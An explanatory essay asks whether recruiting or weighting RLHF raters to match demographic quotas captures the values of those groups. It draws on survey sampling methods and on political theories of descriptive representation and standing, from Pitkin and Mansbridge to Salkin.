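# Does sampling raters by demographic group represent the values of those groups?

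## How raters are chosen and what representing a group could mean

Developers train large language models, the systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude, in stages. The first, pre-training, makes a model good at predicting which words come next in a text. It does not make the model helpful or safe, because a pre-trained model tends to reproduce the patterns in its training text, including offensive ones. Developers therefore add a later stage in which people called raters (many papers call them annotators or labelers) judge the model's answers, and they adjust the model towards the answers the raters preferred. The records of the raters' choices are called preference data.

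Raters disagree, especially about politics, religion and what counts as offensive, so the choice of raters can affect how the finished model behaves. One response is demographic sampling, in which a developer recruits raters, or weights their answers, so that the panel matches a target population in its shares of men and women, age groups, races or education levels. Whether such a panel represents what members of those groups value depends partly on evidence and partly on what "represent" means.

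### How a judgment becomes a training signal

The standard method is reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). *Three Models of RLHF Annotation* (Coyne, 2026) divides it into four steps. First, raters rank alternative answers by some criterion, such as which is less harmful. Second, where several raters judged the same answers, the developer pools their rankings, for instance by majority rule. Third, the developer uses the results to train a second model, the reward model, which scores any answer, including those no rater saw. Finally, the developer adjusts the language model to produce high-scoring answers more often.

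The reward model lets a small group of people have a large effect. *Decoding Alignment* (Chalkidis, 2025), a survey of what the developers of six model families have published about this stage, reports that forty contractors ranked four to nine answers to each prompt when OpenAI trained InstructGPT in 2022. One person who ranks nine answers supplies up to 36 pairwise comparisons. That year, Anthropic's raters held conversations with a model and picked the better of two replies at each turn, and the company published about 160,000 of these comparisons.

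Newer methods change some of the steps. Direct preference optimization trains the language model on the comparisons without a separate reward model. In Constitutional AI, a language model ranks the responses using written principles. People still write those principles, so the problem of whom to ask remains. In Collective Constitutional AI, a variant that Coyne describes, an outside body picked to be representative chooses the principles.

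The makeup of the rater pool can change which answer wins, as an invented example shows. A user writes that their sister is about to marry outside the family's religion and wants help talking her out of it. Answer A drafts a gentle letter that sets out the family's objections. Answer B offers to help the user raise their worries with her but will not argue against the marriage. Neither contains a factual error, and no expert can settle which is better. Suppose that half the population is over forty, and that A is preferred by 60% of people over forty but only 30% of those under forty. Across the population, 45% prefer A, so B wins a majority vote. If four out of five people in the rater pool are over forty, the expected share for A becomes 0.8 × 60% + 0.2 × 30% = 54%, and A wins. The developer then trains the reward model to score A above B, which can also affect answers to other questions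 about weddings and in-laws.

Nobody in the example changed their mind or made a mistake. The large minority's view also disappears whichever answer wins. Xu, Santosh and Plank (2025) object to this in *Position*, arguing that preference datasets routinely collapse several people's judgments into one label, as if dissent were error.

### Convenience pools, quotas, strata and weights

Much rating work relies on a convenience pool, made up of whoever is easy to reach. *Paved with True Intents* (2026), a project on classifying unsafe prompts, used six university students in their early twenties, who did the labelling as coursework. *Rethinking Toxicity Evaluation in Large Language Models* (2025) used 16 men from one country, all with some training in machine learning. Commercial pools are larger but no closer to a cross-section of the population. Three quarters of OpenAI's 2022 raters were under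 35 and nine in ten had a degree, according to Chalkidis, while all of Anthropic's lived in the United States and 68% were white. Later documents give much less detail. Chalkidis, whose survey runs to August 2025, found nothing further from OpenAI about how it hired or prepared raters for GPT-4 and later models.

A convenience pool is appealing partly because it requires no knowledge of the population, but it risks selection bias. In *Position*, Eckman, Plank and Kreuter (2024) treat labelling as a kind of survey and illustrate this bias with a cyclist who is fed up with cars in the bike lane. The cyclist is more likely than others to sign up to label photographs of parking violations, and also more likely to see a violation where others see none. Whenever the same characteristic affects both who takes the job and how they do it, the labels skew towards the judgements of people with that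 characteristic.

Some developers also select raters by their judgments. *PLLuM* (2025), a family of Polish models, admitted only raters whose agreement with expert labels passed a threshold, and reserved controversial prompts for specially trained raters affiliated with NASK, a Polish research institute. This produces consistent labels, but Coyne points out that if the aim is to capture a community's standards, removing people who disagree with the designers defeats it.

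Quota sampling uses some knowledge of the population. The organiser decides how many people to take from each subgroup, then accepts whoever comes, by any convenient route, until every quota is full. Subgroups can combine traits, so one trait with two levels and another with three make six subgroups, each with its own quota. Because the number of subgroups grows quickly as traits are added, an organiser may use marginal quotas instead, which set targets for each trait separately. Marginal quotas don't control how traits combine, so a panel can be half women and half graduates even if every graduate in it is a man.

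To run quotas, an organiser has to know each candidate's traits before selection and get the population's shares from an outside source such as a census. *Statistical inference with non-probability survey samples*, an article published by Statistics Canada, gives four conditions for sound estimates. The quota traits must account for who takes part and who does not. Within each subgroup, inclusion must be close to random. The population shares must be reliable. And people who never answer surveys must resemble those who do on the matter under study. An organiser can look up the shares, but the other conditions concern people who did not take part.

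Stratified sampling uses the same kind of subgroups, called strata, but the organiser selects people at random within each one. In *Representativeness in Statistics, Politics, and Machine Learning*, Chasalow and Levy (2021) credit a 1934 paper by the statistician Jerzy Neyman with helping to establish the method. People can have different chances of being selected, as long as the organiser knows those chances and can correct for them afterwards.

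This method requires more advance knowledge than any other here, because the organiser needs a list that covers the population and shows each person's stratum. OPRE (2024), a research office in the US health department, points out that online panels that people join by choice have no such list. Random selection also does little good if the people selected decline, and Eckman and colleagues suspect that many people have no interest in labelling data for AI. Statisticians disagree about how far one can do without random selection. The Survey Statistician's *Letter from the Editors* (2026) introduces a debate on whether non-probability samples are the future of surveys, in which Changbao Wu answers yes and Li-Chun Zhang answers no.

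Weighting is applied after the ratings are collected. Each rater gets a weight equal to their group's share of the population divided by its share of the pool. In the wedding example, the over-forties make up 50% of the population and 80% of the pool, so each of them counts 0.5/0.8 = 0.625 times, and each under-forty counts 0.5/0.2 = 2.5 times. This is equivalent to multiplying each group's average answer by its population share and adding the results, which gives 0.5 × 60% + 0.5 × 30% = 45%, the true figure. Survey researchers call this method post-stratification.

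Eckman, Ma and colleagues (2025) apply the idea to training data in *Aligning NLP Models with Target Population Perspectives using PAIR*. They simulate a population with equal numbers of two types of rater, A and B, where B is more likely to call a tweet offensive. In their pool, each tweet has six labels from type A and three from type B. The weights are 0.75 for A and 1.5 for B, or 1 and 2 after rescaling, so the method duplicates the type B labels. Each tweet then has six labels from each type, although the six from type B still come from only three people.

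Weighting therefore requires the population's shares and truthful answers from raters about themselves, and some crowdworkers give false answers to protect their privacy. The weights must also use the right characteristics. The simulation is built so that the two types account for every systematic difference between raters. In the wedding example, however, age might be a proxy for religious observance, and weighting by age would then correct the bias only to the extent that age tracks observance. Weighting also cannot make up for the absence of people who had no chance of joining the pool, such as adults who do not use the internet. Caughey, Berinsky and colleagues (2020), writing about unrepresentative opinion polls, stress that correcting them rests on assumptions nobody can fully test.

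Xu and colleagues advise developers to combine these methods by defining the target population, recruiting with stratified quotas, recording who the raters are, and weighting the ratings to correct any remaining imbalance.

### Traits and attitudes

Demographic traits are background facts that a census form can record, such as age, sex, race, education and religious affiliation. An attitude is something a person believes or values. Party, ideology and religious belief count as attitudes here, though other writers draw the line differently or not at all. In their paper on survey methods, Eckman and colleagues discuss raters' age, education and conservatism together as "characteristics", which makes sense for their purpose because selection bias can enter through any of them.

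However, mixing ideology with demographic traits would be misleading when judging demographic sampling. Suppose a panel matches a country on age, sex and ideology, and its verdicts on political prompts also match the country's. That agreement may be due entirely to ideology. Knowing that someone is conservative already tells you something about their opinions, so an organiser who selects raters by ideology is selecting them by opinion. Age is not itself an opinion, though it may correlate with some, and evidence is needed to show how closely.

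Religion involves both traits and attitudes. Belonging to the Catholic Church is a trait, while thinking it wrong to marry outside the Church is an attitude that a Catholic may not hold. Party affiliation is the hardest to classify. It belongs with the attitudes because it expresses a political preference, but it resembles a trait in that many American states keep a register of it and some people take it over from their parents, much as they do a religion.

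The distinction also affects how an organiser can match a panel to the public. Official statistics give the share of people over forty in a country, but not the share who object to interfaith marriage. To match a panel on that objection, the organiser has to ask the raters about it and find a good survey that asked the public the same question.

### Four different questions

According to Chasalow and Levy, "representative" can mean typical of a group, proportionate to a population, accurate, inclusive, or wide in coverage. They conclude that the word usually needs further explanation. Whether a panel of raters is representative involves at least four questions, and a panel can do well on one and badly on another.

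In one sense, a panel is representative if it matches the population's composition, which anyone with the panel's records and a census can check by counting. Gallup, the polling company, notes that online panels typically claim "representation" on this basis, by hitting demographic targets. Someone must first decide which population is meant, and Eckman and colleagues leave open whether it is the people who use a model or the people it affects. Someone must also choose which traits to match. Chasalow and Levy distinguish two reasons for choosing a trait: it correlates with the views under study, or it matters socially and politically whether or not it correlates with anything. Coyne distinguishes a diverse panel, which contains many kinds of people, from a representative one, which contains them in roughly the population's proportions.

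A panel can match the population's demographics without reproducing the distribution of views within each group. In the wedding example, quotas might make the panel exactly half over forty, matching the population. But if the older people who do online rating are less religious than their contemporaries, perhaps only 35% of them would choose A, compared with 60% of all over-forties. The panel's total for A would then be 32.5% instead of 45%. *Comments on "Statistical inference with non-probability survey samples"* describes an extreme version, in which an organisation could send in volunteers whose claimed demographics match the population's and who all give the answer it wants. Matching on one trait to capture another works when the two are closely linked. Chasalow and Levy repeat a textbook example in which a statistician selects people whose left arms are of average length in order to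 estimate the average right arm, but the lengths of a person's arms are unusually closely linked.

A person's group may be a weak guide to what that person thinks. In the example, the best guess for anyone over forty is A, which is wrong for 40% of them, and the best guess for anyone younger is B, which is wrong for 30%. Guessing by age is right 65% of the time, compared with 55% for always guessing B. So a panel could reproduce each group's views exactly even if knowing a person's group did little to predict that person's view. Inferring an individual's view from the group's average is the ecological fallacy, and small panels make this mistake more likely. Once an organiser has crossed three or four traits, a subgroup may contain a single rater, whose one answer can't show a 60-40 split. Treating that answer as the group's assumes that group members are largely interchangeable.

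Statistical tests cannot settle whether raters have standing to speak for their group. Suppose a panel passes every test. Its older members still accepted a paid task from a company, and other people over forty did not choose them, cannot dismiss them and have probably never heard of them. People have long confused resembling a group statistically with having standing to speak for it. In the 1930s and 1940s, as Chasalow and Levy recount, George Gallup promoted his opinion polls as miniature electorates that would restore the voice of the common man, though polling also served businesses, newspapers and parties. Coyne distinguishes raters whose answers are evidence of what a community thinks from raters who have some authority to decide on its behalf. Political theorists disagree about whether sharing a trait with people gives someone any claim to represent them.

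## When sharing a trait makes someone a representative

Long before opinion polls, people argued over whether representatives should resemble those they represent. During the debates over the American constitution, James Madison favoured large electorates because he expected voters in them to choose people wiser and better educated than themselves. The Anti-Federalists, who opposed the constitution, replied that ordinary citizens would then never win seats and that the assembly would represent only the rich. The Anti-Federalists lost, and the political theorist Anne Phillips (2000) recounts in *Democracy and the Representation of Difference and The Politics of Presence* that the question of whether assemblies should resemble their publics then dropped out of serious discussion. It came back in the 1970s and 1980s, when women's groups and Black activists began asking who could legitimately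 speak for whom.

### Resembling people and acting for them

Modern discussion of representation usually starts from *The Concept of Representation* (1967) by the political theorist Hanna Pitkin. Pitkin studied how people use the word "representation" and distinguished four views of it, which the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Political Representation* sets out. Imagine a member of parliament for a fishing town. On the formalistic view, she represents the town because it elected her and can vote her out. On the symbolic view, she represents it if the townspeople accept her as standing for them. On the descriptive view, she represents it if she is like the townspeople, for example because she grew up there and worked on the boats. On the substantive view, she represents it if the policies she pursues serve its interests.

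A person can meet one of these standards and fail another. A lawyer from the capital who has never been to sea may win the town better fishing rights than a former deckhand would. Pitkin held that representing people means acting "in the interest of the represented, in a manner responsive to them". She objected to the descriptive view because likeness doesn't determine what a representative will do, and constituents can't hold anyone to account for it. They can ask a member why she voted for a limit on cod catches, but it makes no sense to ask her to justify having been born by the harbour. Pitkin concluded that descriptive representation left "no room for representation as accountability".

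The English word "represent" can mean either acting on someone's behalf or portraying something as a picture does, so the two ideas are easy to confuse. *Constructivism and the Logic of Political Representation* points out that German has a separate verb for each, *vertreten* for acting on someone's behalf and *darstellen* for portraying. A panel of raters that matches the census portrays the population, but that match alone does not mean the panel acts on the population's behalf.

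### Phillips on presence, Young on what a group shares

Phillips contrasts two ideas of fair representation. Under a "politics of ideas", an assembly is fair if its members hold opinions in roughly the same proportions as voters do. John Stuart Mill argued for this in 1861. He wanted every sizeable minority of opinion to win its share of seats, and did not care whether members came from different classes or trades. Under a "politics of presence", the assembly must also include people from the groups that make up the public. In a 2017 article for the LSE, Phillips asks whether it isn't a problem if lawmakers are overwhelmingly men, or overwhelmingly people who have never experienced discrimination or economic insecurity.

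According to the Stanford Encyclopedia, she gives four reasons why presence matters. Members of disadvantaged groups gain role models. Including them partly compensates for past and continuing injustice. They raise interests that others overlook. A more diverse assembly encourages people to take part in politics and to regard its decisions as legitimate. Only the argument about overlooked interests bears directly on whether decisions reflect what a group's members want or need. The other three could hold even if no vote in the assembly changed.

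The argument about overlooked interests is stronger when representatives have more discretion. If they only carried out the programme they campaigned on, Phillips says, it would hardly matter whether they were Black or white, women or men. But voters also want representatives to use their own judgement. That judgement depends on knowledge, much of which comes from experience, so an assembly whose members have similar lives will tend to make skewed decisions.

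Phillips allows that outsiders may sometimes represent a group. She finds it plausible that a well-informed agricultural expert could represent farmers' interests, but much less plausible that a male expert on gender could represent women's perspectives. An outsider can study a group's interests, but a perspective belongs to people who look at things from a particular position.

Iris Marion Young, another political theorist, developed that distinction further. She defines interests as whatever determines a person's prospects in life, such as material resources, and opinions as a person's values, principles and priorities. A social perspective is harder to define, but it shows in the questions a person raises when people discuss what to do. Members of a group can share a perspective without sharing an opinion. In the earlier example, a user wants help talking a sister out of marrying outside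 the family's religion. People from a small religious minority might all think to ask which faith the children would grow up in, because they have seen families fall out over it. Some would want the chatbot to write the letter, and others would be appalled.

Young therefore rejected the idea that representatives should be identical to the people they represent. She gave the example of a Latino representative who speaks for straight Latinos at the expense of gay and lesbian ones. Any one person who represents many will leave something out, and she did not think a representative's legitimacy depended mainly on similarity. She valued the exchange between differently placed people. *Social Difference as a Political Resource* argues that when groups tell one another about their experiences, they correct the biases of whichever group has dominated the discussion and build a fuller account of how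 society works, a benefit that requires them to communicate.

### Mansbridge's conditional yes

Jane Mansbridge (1999), in *Should Blacks Represent Blacks and Women Represent Women?*, gives the most detailed account of when sharing a trait with constituents helps. She agrees with Pitkin that a representative's main job is to serve people's substantive interests, so descriptive representation is justified mostly by how it contributes to that. She counts shared experience as well as visible characteristics, so a legislator who has farmed is to that extent a descriptive representative of farmers.

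Mansbridge distinguishes two forms of descriptive representation, which she thinks theorists confused when they dismissed the idea, as they often did, by saying that nobody would want morons to represent morons. In the microcosmic form, the entire assembly is a miniature of the population, which in practice requires a lottery or something like it. She expects such an assembly to be less skilled at lawmaking than career legislators, although her study of New England town meetings persuaded her that ordinary citizens would cope. In the selective form, the designers of an institution raise particular groups' share of seats toward their share of the population, for instance by reserving seats or redrawing districts. This makes sense only if something in the existing system keeps those groups below the numbers that chance would produce. If that obstacle has nothing to do with ability, removing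 it barely reduces the assembly's talent.

Quotas for raters are usually the selective form, since they correct for pools that are, for example, too young and too highly educated. A true random sample of the public would be microcosmic. The worry about talent is weaker for raters than for legislators, because deciding whether a chatbot should help with the letter to the sister takes no professional training, though checking a chatbot's advice on drug doses does.

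Mansbridge then describes four contexts in which a disadvantaged group has reason to want its own members as representatives. One is distrust between groups. Where one group has long dominated another, it tends not to listen, and the subordinate group has learned not to trust it. People who have had similar experiences can understand each other's signals more easily. An older version of the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Political Representation* reports a similar argument by Melissa Williams. She holds that repeated betrayals by white citizens gave African Americans good reason to distrust white representatives, and that representatives from the group can partly repair the relationship.

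Mansbridge illustrates the point with the Equal Rights Amendment, a proposed guarantee of sex equality in the US constitution. In 1970 Birch Bayh, a sympathetic male senator, suggested wording modelled on the existing Fourteenth Amendment. The campaigners distrusted him, all the more because one of his staff reportedly called them hysterical, and rejected his wording. Unclear wording later became a main cause of the amendment's failure. Mansbridge thinks a powerful woman senator might have persuaded them to accept Bayh's version, and that the states would then very probably have ratified it. Nobody can check that, but the example shows how distrust can keep a group from getting something it wants.

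Another context is what she calls uncrystallised interests, which are issues so new that parties and candidates have taken no position on them. In 1993, Senator Jesse Helms tried to use an unrelated bill to renew the design patent for the United Daughters of the Confederacy's emblem, which featured the Confederate flag. Carol Moseley-Braun, the only Black member of the Senate, objected and persuaded enough colleagues to reverse their votes. Her voters could not have chosen her for her views on that patent, but they could expect someone with her experience to notice the flag and object to it.

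The remaining contexts concern a history of exclusion. Where the law once barred a group from voting, seeing its members in office changes what everyone else believes about who is fit to rule. It can also make members of the group feel that they were present when decisions were made, and so accept the system as legitimate. Mansbridge counts these as real benefits but says they are unrelated to substantive representation.

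### Which groups, and how many from each

Someone has to choose which groups get selective representation. In 1981, James Morone and Theodore Marmor mocked a law requiring health advisory boards to be "broadly representative" of the local population. They wrote that representing redheads or left-handed people would defy common sense, and asked whether Lithuanians should be represented too. Mansbridge notes that many theorists thought this objection was unanswerable. She answers it by distinguishing two functions of a democratic body.

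In deliberation, members try to work out which policies are good for everyone, which are good for particular groups, and where those groups' interests conflict. In aggregation, they settle those conflicts by counting votes. Left-handed people belong in a deliberation when their perspective is relevant, as in a discussion about the design of surgical instruments, and they need weight in a vote when their interests conflict with other people's. The same test applies to redheads and Lithuanians, so no fixed list of traits is right for every decision. This suggests that developers should choose traits to suit the prompts. Religious affiliation matters more for the letter to the sister than for a question about parking, and a single panel matched to the census may be balanced on the wrong traits for both.

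For groups that might deserve special measures across the board, she adds a historical test. A group is a good candidate if it has fewer seats than chance would give it, its members think themselves able to represent themselves, and dominant groups have at some point deliberately made it hard or illegal for them to do so. *Electoral quotas and group representation* (2020) finds that the groups that actually have quotas around the world vary a great deal, despite the criteria theorists have proposed.

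Mansbridge argues that deliberation needs representatives who resemble their constituents far more than aggregation, the counting of votes, does. A right-handed legislator has enough incentive to vote for left-handers' interests if ignoring them would lose the next election. For aggregation, democratic theory requires only that power serve each set of interests in proportion to the number of people who have them, no matter who casts the votes. Deliberation is open-ended, and nobody can tell a representative in advance what will need to be said, so it helps to include someone who has lived with the problem.

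In theory, a deliberation needs only one such person, since an insight counts the same however many people voice it. Mansbridge gives four reasons why disadvantaged groups need proportional numbers in practice. First, several members exploring a subject together come up with more than one alone. Second, people are readier to voice a minority view if others are there to back them, and the majority is readier to believe that the view is widely held. Third, legislatures do much of their work in committees, and a lone member can't sit on all of them. Fourth, and most important, she says, every group disagrees internally. For example, two Black members of Congress took very different positions. William Gray, as chairman of the House Budget Committee, did not support the Congressional Black Caucus's alternative budget, while George Crockett condemned the State Department for refusing Yasir Arafat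 a visa. Having both in Congress represented African Americans far more richly than having only one of them would have.

Aggregation requires each group to have votes in proportion to its size, but Mansbridge does not think this is enough to make a decision legitimate. A group with a tenth of the votes loses every time the other nine tenths unite against it. She says proportionality comes close enough to fairness only with strong protection for minority rights and either shared power or interests that cut across group lines, so that the same people don't always lose.

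### Quotas and the danger of essentialism

Mansbridge worries most about essentialism, the assumption that all members of a group share some essential nature that no outsider has. Insisting that women must represent women implies that men can't, and by the same reasoning that women can't represent men. It also implies that any woman represents all women equally, whatever her politics or race. The better-off members of the group then usually define what its members have in common. Feminist organisations that appealed to "sisterhood", for example, described it mainly through the concerns of white middle-class women.

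Phillips takes the objection seriously and has two replies. First, she argues that if we refuse to sort people into groups, we can no longer describe the disadvantages they suffer because others sort them. Second, she distinguishes between representing a group and including its members. New Zealand's Māori seats come close to representing a group, because voters on a separate Māori roll elect the people who hold them. This makes their holders accountable to those voters, but it can confine the representatives to group affairs. Raising the number of women in parliament only includes members of a group. It does not assume that women agree, so it does not guarantee that the women elected will speak for women.

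Demographic sampling of raters is inclusion in Phillips's sense, because no group elects its raters. Its defenders can avoid the charge of essentialism by saying they only want a wider range of people in the pool, but then they can't present the answers of the six or seven older women on a panel as the views of older women in general.

Mansbridge has become more favourable to quotas. In 1999 she thought permanent quotas relatively undesirable because they are rigid and encourage people to see any woman as a stand-in for all women. She preferred looser methods, such as training for candidates from excluded groups. By the time of *Quota Problems* (2006), she believed that descriptive representation by gender improved outcomes for women in every country where anyone had measured its effect, and that no existing country could achieve such representation on a significant scale without some kind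 of quota. She still wanted quotas in their most flexible form, because the need for them should shrink as conditions improve.

Mansbridge (2023) moved further in *“A Contingent ‘Yes’” Revisited*, a reply to other scholars. She was now "far more sanguine" about some quotas, at least outside the United States, partly because of Anna Catalano Weeks's work on gender quotas that national laws impose on parties. She doubted that extending legal quotas to many other disadvantaged groups would be politically possible. Strong norms can have some of the same effect. In 2020, 57% of Democrats in the US House of Representatives were white, compared with 64% of the country in that year's census. She also made an exception for treaties that give a people a right to its own representatives, especially an Indigenous people with a history of deep injustice. In those cases, her four contexts are nearly irrelevant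 and the treaty should prevail.

A quota sets how many members of a group to include, but not which ones. In *Preferable descriptive representatives*, Suzanne Dovi argues that some descriptive representatives are preferable to others, and recommends choosing those who have a strong mutual relationship with the dispossessed subgroups of a historically disadvantaged group. A wealthy member of a poor minority who has no ties to its poorer members would meet the quota but not Dovi's criterion. The forms that raters fill in can establish their age, sex and education, but not whether they have such ties.

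### What legislators do for their groups

Some of the earliest evidence counted against descriptive representation. Irene Diamond's 1977 study found that most women legislators in New Hampshire, which had more of them than any other state, did not see themselves as acting for women. Mansbridge explains that the job paid $200 a year and attracted little competition, so it drew many older homemakers with little interest in a political career. The same conditions that brought many women into the legislature also made those women unlikely to press women's claims. Selection bias in paid rating work could have a similar effect.

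Carol Swain, who studied Black members of Congress in depth, concluded in 1993 that electing more of them would not necessarily do more for the tangible interests of Black Americans. One difficulty was how states drew districts. Concentrating Black voters in a few districts can elect a few more Black members but many more Republicans elsewhere, which can leave Black voters worse served if white Democrats serve their interests much better than white Republicans do. Another difficulty was complacency. One Black member told Swain that Black voters were so loyal to their incumbents that they did not keep watch on them.

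Later findings are more favourable, but they differ from group to group. Claudine Gay found that African Americans were more likely to contact their representative if that person was also African American. When Elizabeth Haynes repeated the study with women, she found no such effect. David Broockman found that Black legislators were more likely than others to answer Black citizens who asked for help, even when those citizens lived outside their districts and could not vote for them. This is good evidence that some legislators care about their group for its own sake. In many American states, it was women legislators who put marital rape and similar issues on the agenda. Weeks found that gender quotas had their greatest effect on right-wing parties and on issues such as parental leave, which party leaders might otherwise avoid because such issues divide their own side.

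These effects have limits. Mansbridge reports two reviews finding that a legislator's party predicts positions on several feminist issues better than the legislator's sex does, although sex has an effect of its own. Party counts as an attitude here, so an attitude was the better guide in those cases, but party leaders can also pressure legislators, and raters face no such pressure. One example comes from Britain, where the 1997 election raised the share of women in the House of Commons from about 9% to 18%, and the new Labour government soon proposed ending special benefits for single parents. Most of the new women had been elected as Labour candidates, and Phillips asks what right they would have had to set their own views against the party's.

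Nearly all this evidence concerns what legislators do, such as answering letters, raising subjects, drafting bills and persuading colleagues. It shows that people from a group often use such powers on the group's behalf, but not that their private opinions match the spread of opinion in the group, which is what a developer needs to know about raters.

### Raters who never meet

Mansbridge's main argument for descriptive representation is that it improves deliberation. That argument does not apply to most rating work, because raters' judgments are usually aggregated without the raters seeing or discussing one another's choices.

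Mansbridge thinks aggregation doesn't require legislators to resemble their constituents, because those who differ will still serve them if they fear losing their seats. That reason doesn't apply to raters either, since they don't face election. Raters do something closer to what she calls introspective representation, in which legislators vote for what they themselves think right and trust that their constituents would agree. A rural legislator in Illinois told her that he knew what his constituents thought about the Equal Rights Amendment because "they were brought up the same way that I am, or was". Mansbridge accepts this as a legitimate way to represent people, provided that the legislator shares a whole cluster of experiences with constituents and that voters have had a fair chance to judge whether he does, from how he talks and what he has done as well as from how he looks. A developer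 filling a quota knows only a few traits recorded on a form, so whether the raters' own judgments represent their groups depends on how closely those traits correlate with values.

Young's distinction adds a difficulty, because a choice between answer A and answer B records an opinion, and members of a group may well not share opinions. They are more likely to share a perspective, which shows in the questions they raise, but most rating forms have no place for questions. The rater who wonders about the children's religion still has to choose A or B, and the developer never learns that the subject came up.

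The argument from uncrystallised interests survives best, at least in part. People ask chatbots about things that no party has a policy on and no polling firm asks about, and someone with relevant experience may see harm in an answer that looks harmless to others. Mansbridge notes in her 2023 essay that experience can have this effect without the person being aware of it. But Moseley-Braun won because she could speak. If nine senators had rated the flag patent separately and only she had seen anything wrong with it, she would have lost eight to one and nobody would have known why she objected. A developer could preserve more of what such a person notices, without holding a meeting, by collecting written reasons or by reviewing any answer that a single rater flags as harmful. Young, in *Representação Política, Identidade e Minorias*, a Portuguese translation of a chapter she published in 2000,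 observes that theorists too readily picture democratic communication as people gathered in one place.

Distrust matters less for raters than for legislators, because raters have no constituents who need to approach them. But Mansbridge's point that people with common experiences can communicate in a kind of shorthand still applies. A rater who knows a group's slang may recognise a joke that an outsider would mark as abuse. This is a reason to give such prompts to people who understand them, but not to match the whole rater pool to the census.

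Only some of Mansbridge's reasons for wanting proportional numbers apply to raters. Raters who work alone can't develop ideas together, and they don't need allies to give them the courage to disagree, because nobody is watching. Her argument about committees does apply, because developers split rating work into thousands of small panels. If a group makes up 10% of the pool and each prompt goes to three raters at random, the chance that none of them belongs to the group is 0.9 × 0.9 × 0.9, or about 73%. The group still casts a tenth of the votes overall, but most prompts never reach any of its members. Disagreement within groups also matters as much for raters as for legislators, so developers need many raters from each group, chosen to differ from one another. Even with the right numbers, her warning about permanent minorities applies to any developer who pools ratings by majority vote.

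The makeup of a rater panel matters more when raters have more discretion, as Phillips's argument about party programmes implies. They have a lot of discretion if the instructions simply ask them to choose the answer they think is better. But if a developer gives them a detailed rulebook and dismisses those who depart from it, the people who wrote the rulebook have made most of the value judgements, and a balanced panel will do little to change them.

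Mansbridge's remaining arguments, about who seems fit to rule and whether people accept the system as legitimate, apply only if the public can see who is taking part. Raters are anonymous, but a company could announce that its panel mirrors the nation, and some people might then trust its chatbot more. Mansbridge lists this kind of trust as both a benefit and a drawback of descriptive representation, because a representative's traits can falsely reassure people that someone is looking after their interests. Voters who discover otherwise can at least choose someone else at the next election.

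## Whether a rater has standing to speak for a group

A group cannot vote out its raters as voters can vote out a representative who misleads them. If raters speak for a group, something other than an election must give them the standing to do so. Standing is separate from accuracy. A polling firm could predict a town's vote exactly and still have no right to cast the town's ballots, and an elected representative who misjudges the town's views still represents it until the next election.

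Suppose a developer wants religious minorities on its panel and recruits Meera, a Jain, to fill a quota. She is shown a joke that a chatbot wrote when a user asked for one about Jains, whose religion forbids harming living creatures. In the joke, a Jain pest controller politely asks the ants to leave. Meera laughs and marks it as inoffensive. The developer now knows that one Jain didn't mind the joke. Whether her answer counts for more than that depends on what the developer asked her to do and whether anyone authorized her to do it.

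### Representatives nobody elected

In *The Problem of Speaking for Others*, Alcoff (1991) asked whether it is ever valid to speak for people who are unlike oneself or less privileged, and by what criteria. Some feminists had concluded that speaking for others was arrogant and illegitimate, even when a woman spoke for other women. Alcoff did not go that far, because a rule of speaking only for oneself would leave many people without an advocate. She wanted speakers to examine why they wish to speak, how their social position affects what they say, whom they answer to and what effects their words are likely to have. But only people who know they are speaking for others can follow this advice, and Meera thinks she is only giving her own opinion of a joke.

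In *The Representative Claim* (2006), Michael Saward argues that theorists should study representation as a claim that an audience may accept or reject, rather than as a fact that elections produce. Someone makes the claim by presenting a person or body as standing for something, and the theory does not depend on what the representative intends. In Meera's case, the developer makes the claim by presenting the panel as standing for the public's values, while Meera herself claims nothing. The audience includes customers, journalists and regulators.

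Audiences can accept bad claims to speak for a group. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy notes that a related theory by Andrew Rehfeld, which defines a representative as whoever the relevant audience accepts as one, allows undemocratic representation. Saward, in *Making Representations*, answers that a claim gains some democratic legitimacy when an "appropriate constituency" accepts it under certain conditions. For a claim about what Jains find offensive, that constituency is presumably Jains, not the developer's customers. But Jains can't reject a claim they have never heard, and few people learn who rated a chatbot's jokes.

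In *The Conscription of Informal Political Representatives* (2021), the philosopher Wendy Salkin argues that a person can become a group's representative without claiming or wanting to be one, if an audience sincerely takes them to speak or act for the group. She imagines Ambor, a student who grew up in Jamaica and sits in an American seminar with 14 white classmates. When the discussion turns to growing up Black in the United States, everyone looks at her. Her classmates know where she grew up and should know better, but what she says will still influence how they see Black Americans. Salkin calls this conscription, and its signs include inviting someone to stand in for a group and relying on that person's word about what the group's members want. A developer does both if it recruits Meera because she is a Jain and then uses her answer to decide how its chatbot should joke about Jains.

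Sincerity matters in this account. During the Montgomery bus boycott, the city's mayor negotiated with Martin Luther King, whom he recognised as the spokesman of the city's Black residents. In January 1956 the mayor announced a settlement with three little-known Black ministers from outside King's organisation. On Salkin's reading, he did not believe the ministers spoke for Black residents but wanted other people to believe it. A company that assembles a varied panel for publicity and ignores its answers is in much the same position.

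Salkin thinks audiences have duties because they can turn people into representatives. They should ask whether the person knows enough about the group, whether the person is willing, and whether the group's members accept the person. Members of a dominant group who habitually treat members of a subordinated group as interchangeable should start with a presumption against taking any one member of that group as a spokesperson. A developer that knows only which box Meera ticked cannot tell whether she knows enough about Jains or whether other Jains accept her. Her willingness to do paid rating work does not show that she is willing to represent them.

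In *Democracy within, justice without* (2021), Salkin argues that people who informally represent oppressed or marginalised groups should consult them, welcome their criticism, tell them what is being done in their name and train possible replacements. These duties grow with the representative's influence. One rater has little influence over an audience, although the reward model can extend her judgment to jokes she never saw. Meera works alone and anonymously, so she can hardly consult anyone. The developer could more easily carry out these duties by publishing disputed examples, consulting Jain organisations, taking complaints and continuing to recruit new Jain raters.

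Townsend and Lupin (2021), in *Representation and Epistemic Violence*, object that Salkin gives audiences too much power. If an audience can make someone a spokesperson by treating them as one, a government could obtain a community's consent by talking only to the members who will give it. They hold that a person speaks for a group only if the group has authorised the person, the person intends to speak for it, and the audience recognises this. Authorisation can be informal, as when someone takes on the role and nobody objects.

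Townsend and Lupin illustrate the danger with REDD+, a United Nations programme to reduce emissions from deforestation, which requires organisers to consult local communities. In Uganda, NGOs divided the population into groups such as bricklayers, charcoal dealers and timber traders, and invited "representatives" who had no mandate from those groups. In Nigeria, organisers invited villagers whom they considered typical. Townsend and Lupin accept that typical members might be useful for gathering data about a group. The error was counting their attendance as consultation, which made it appear that communities with a right to be heard had spoken when they had not. A developer that fills a quota and then claims to have consulted Jains makes the same error.

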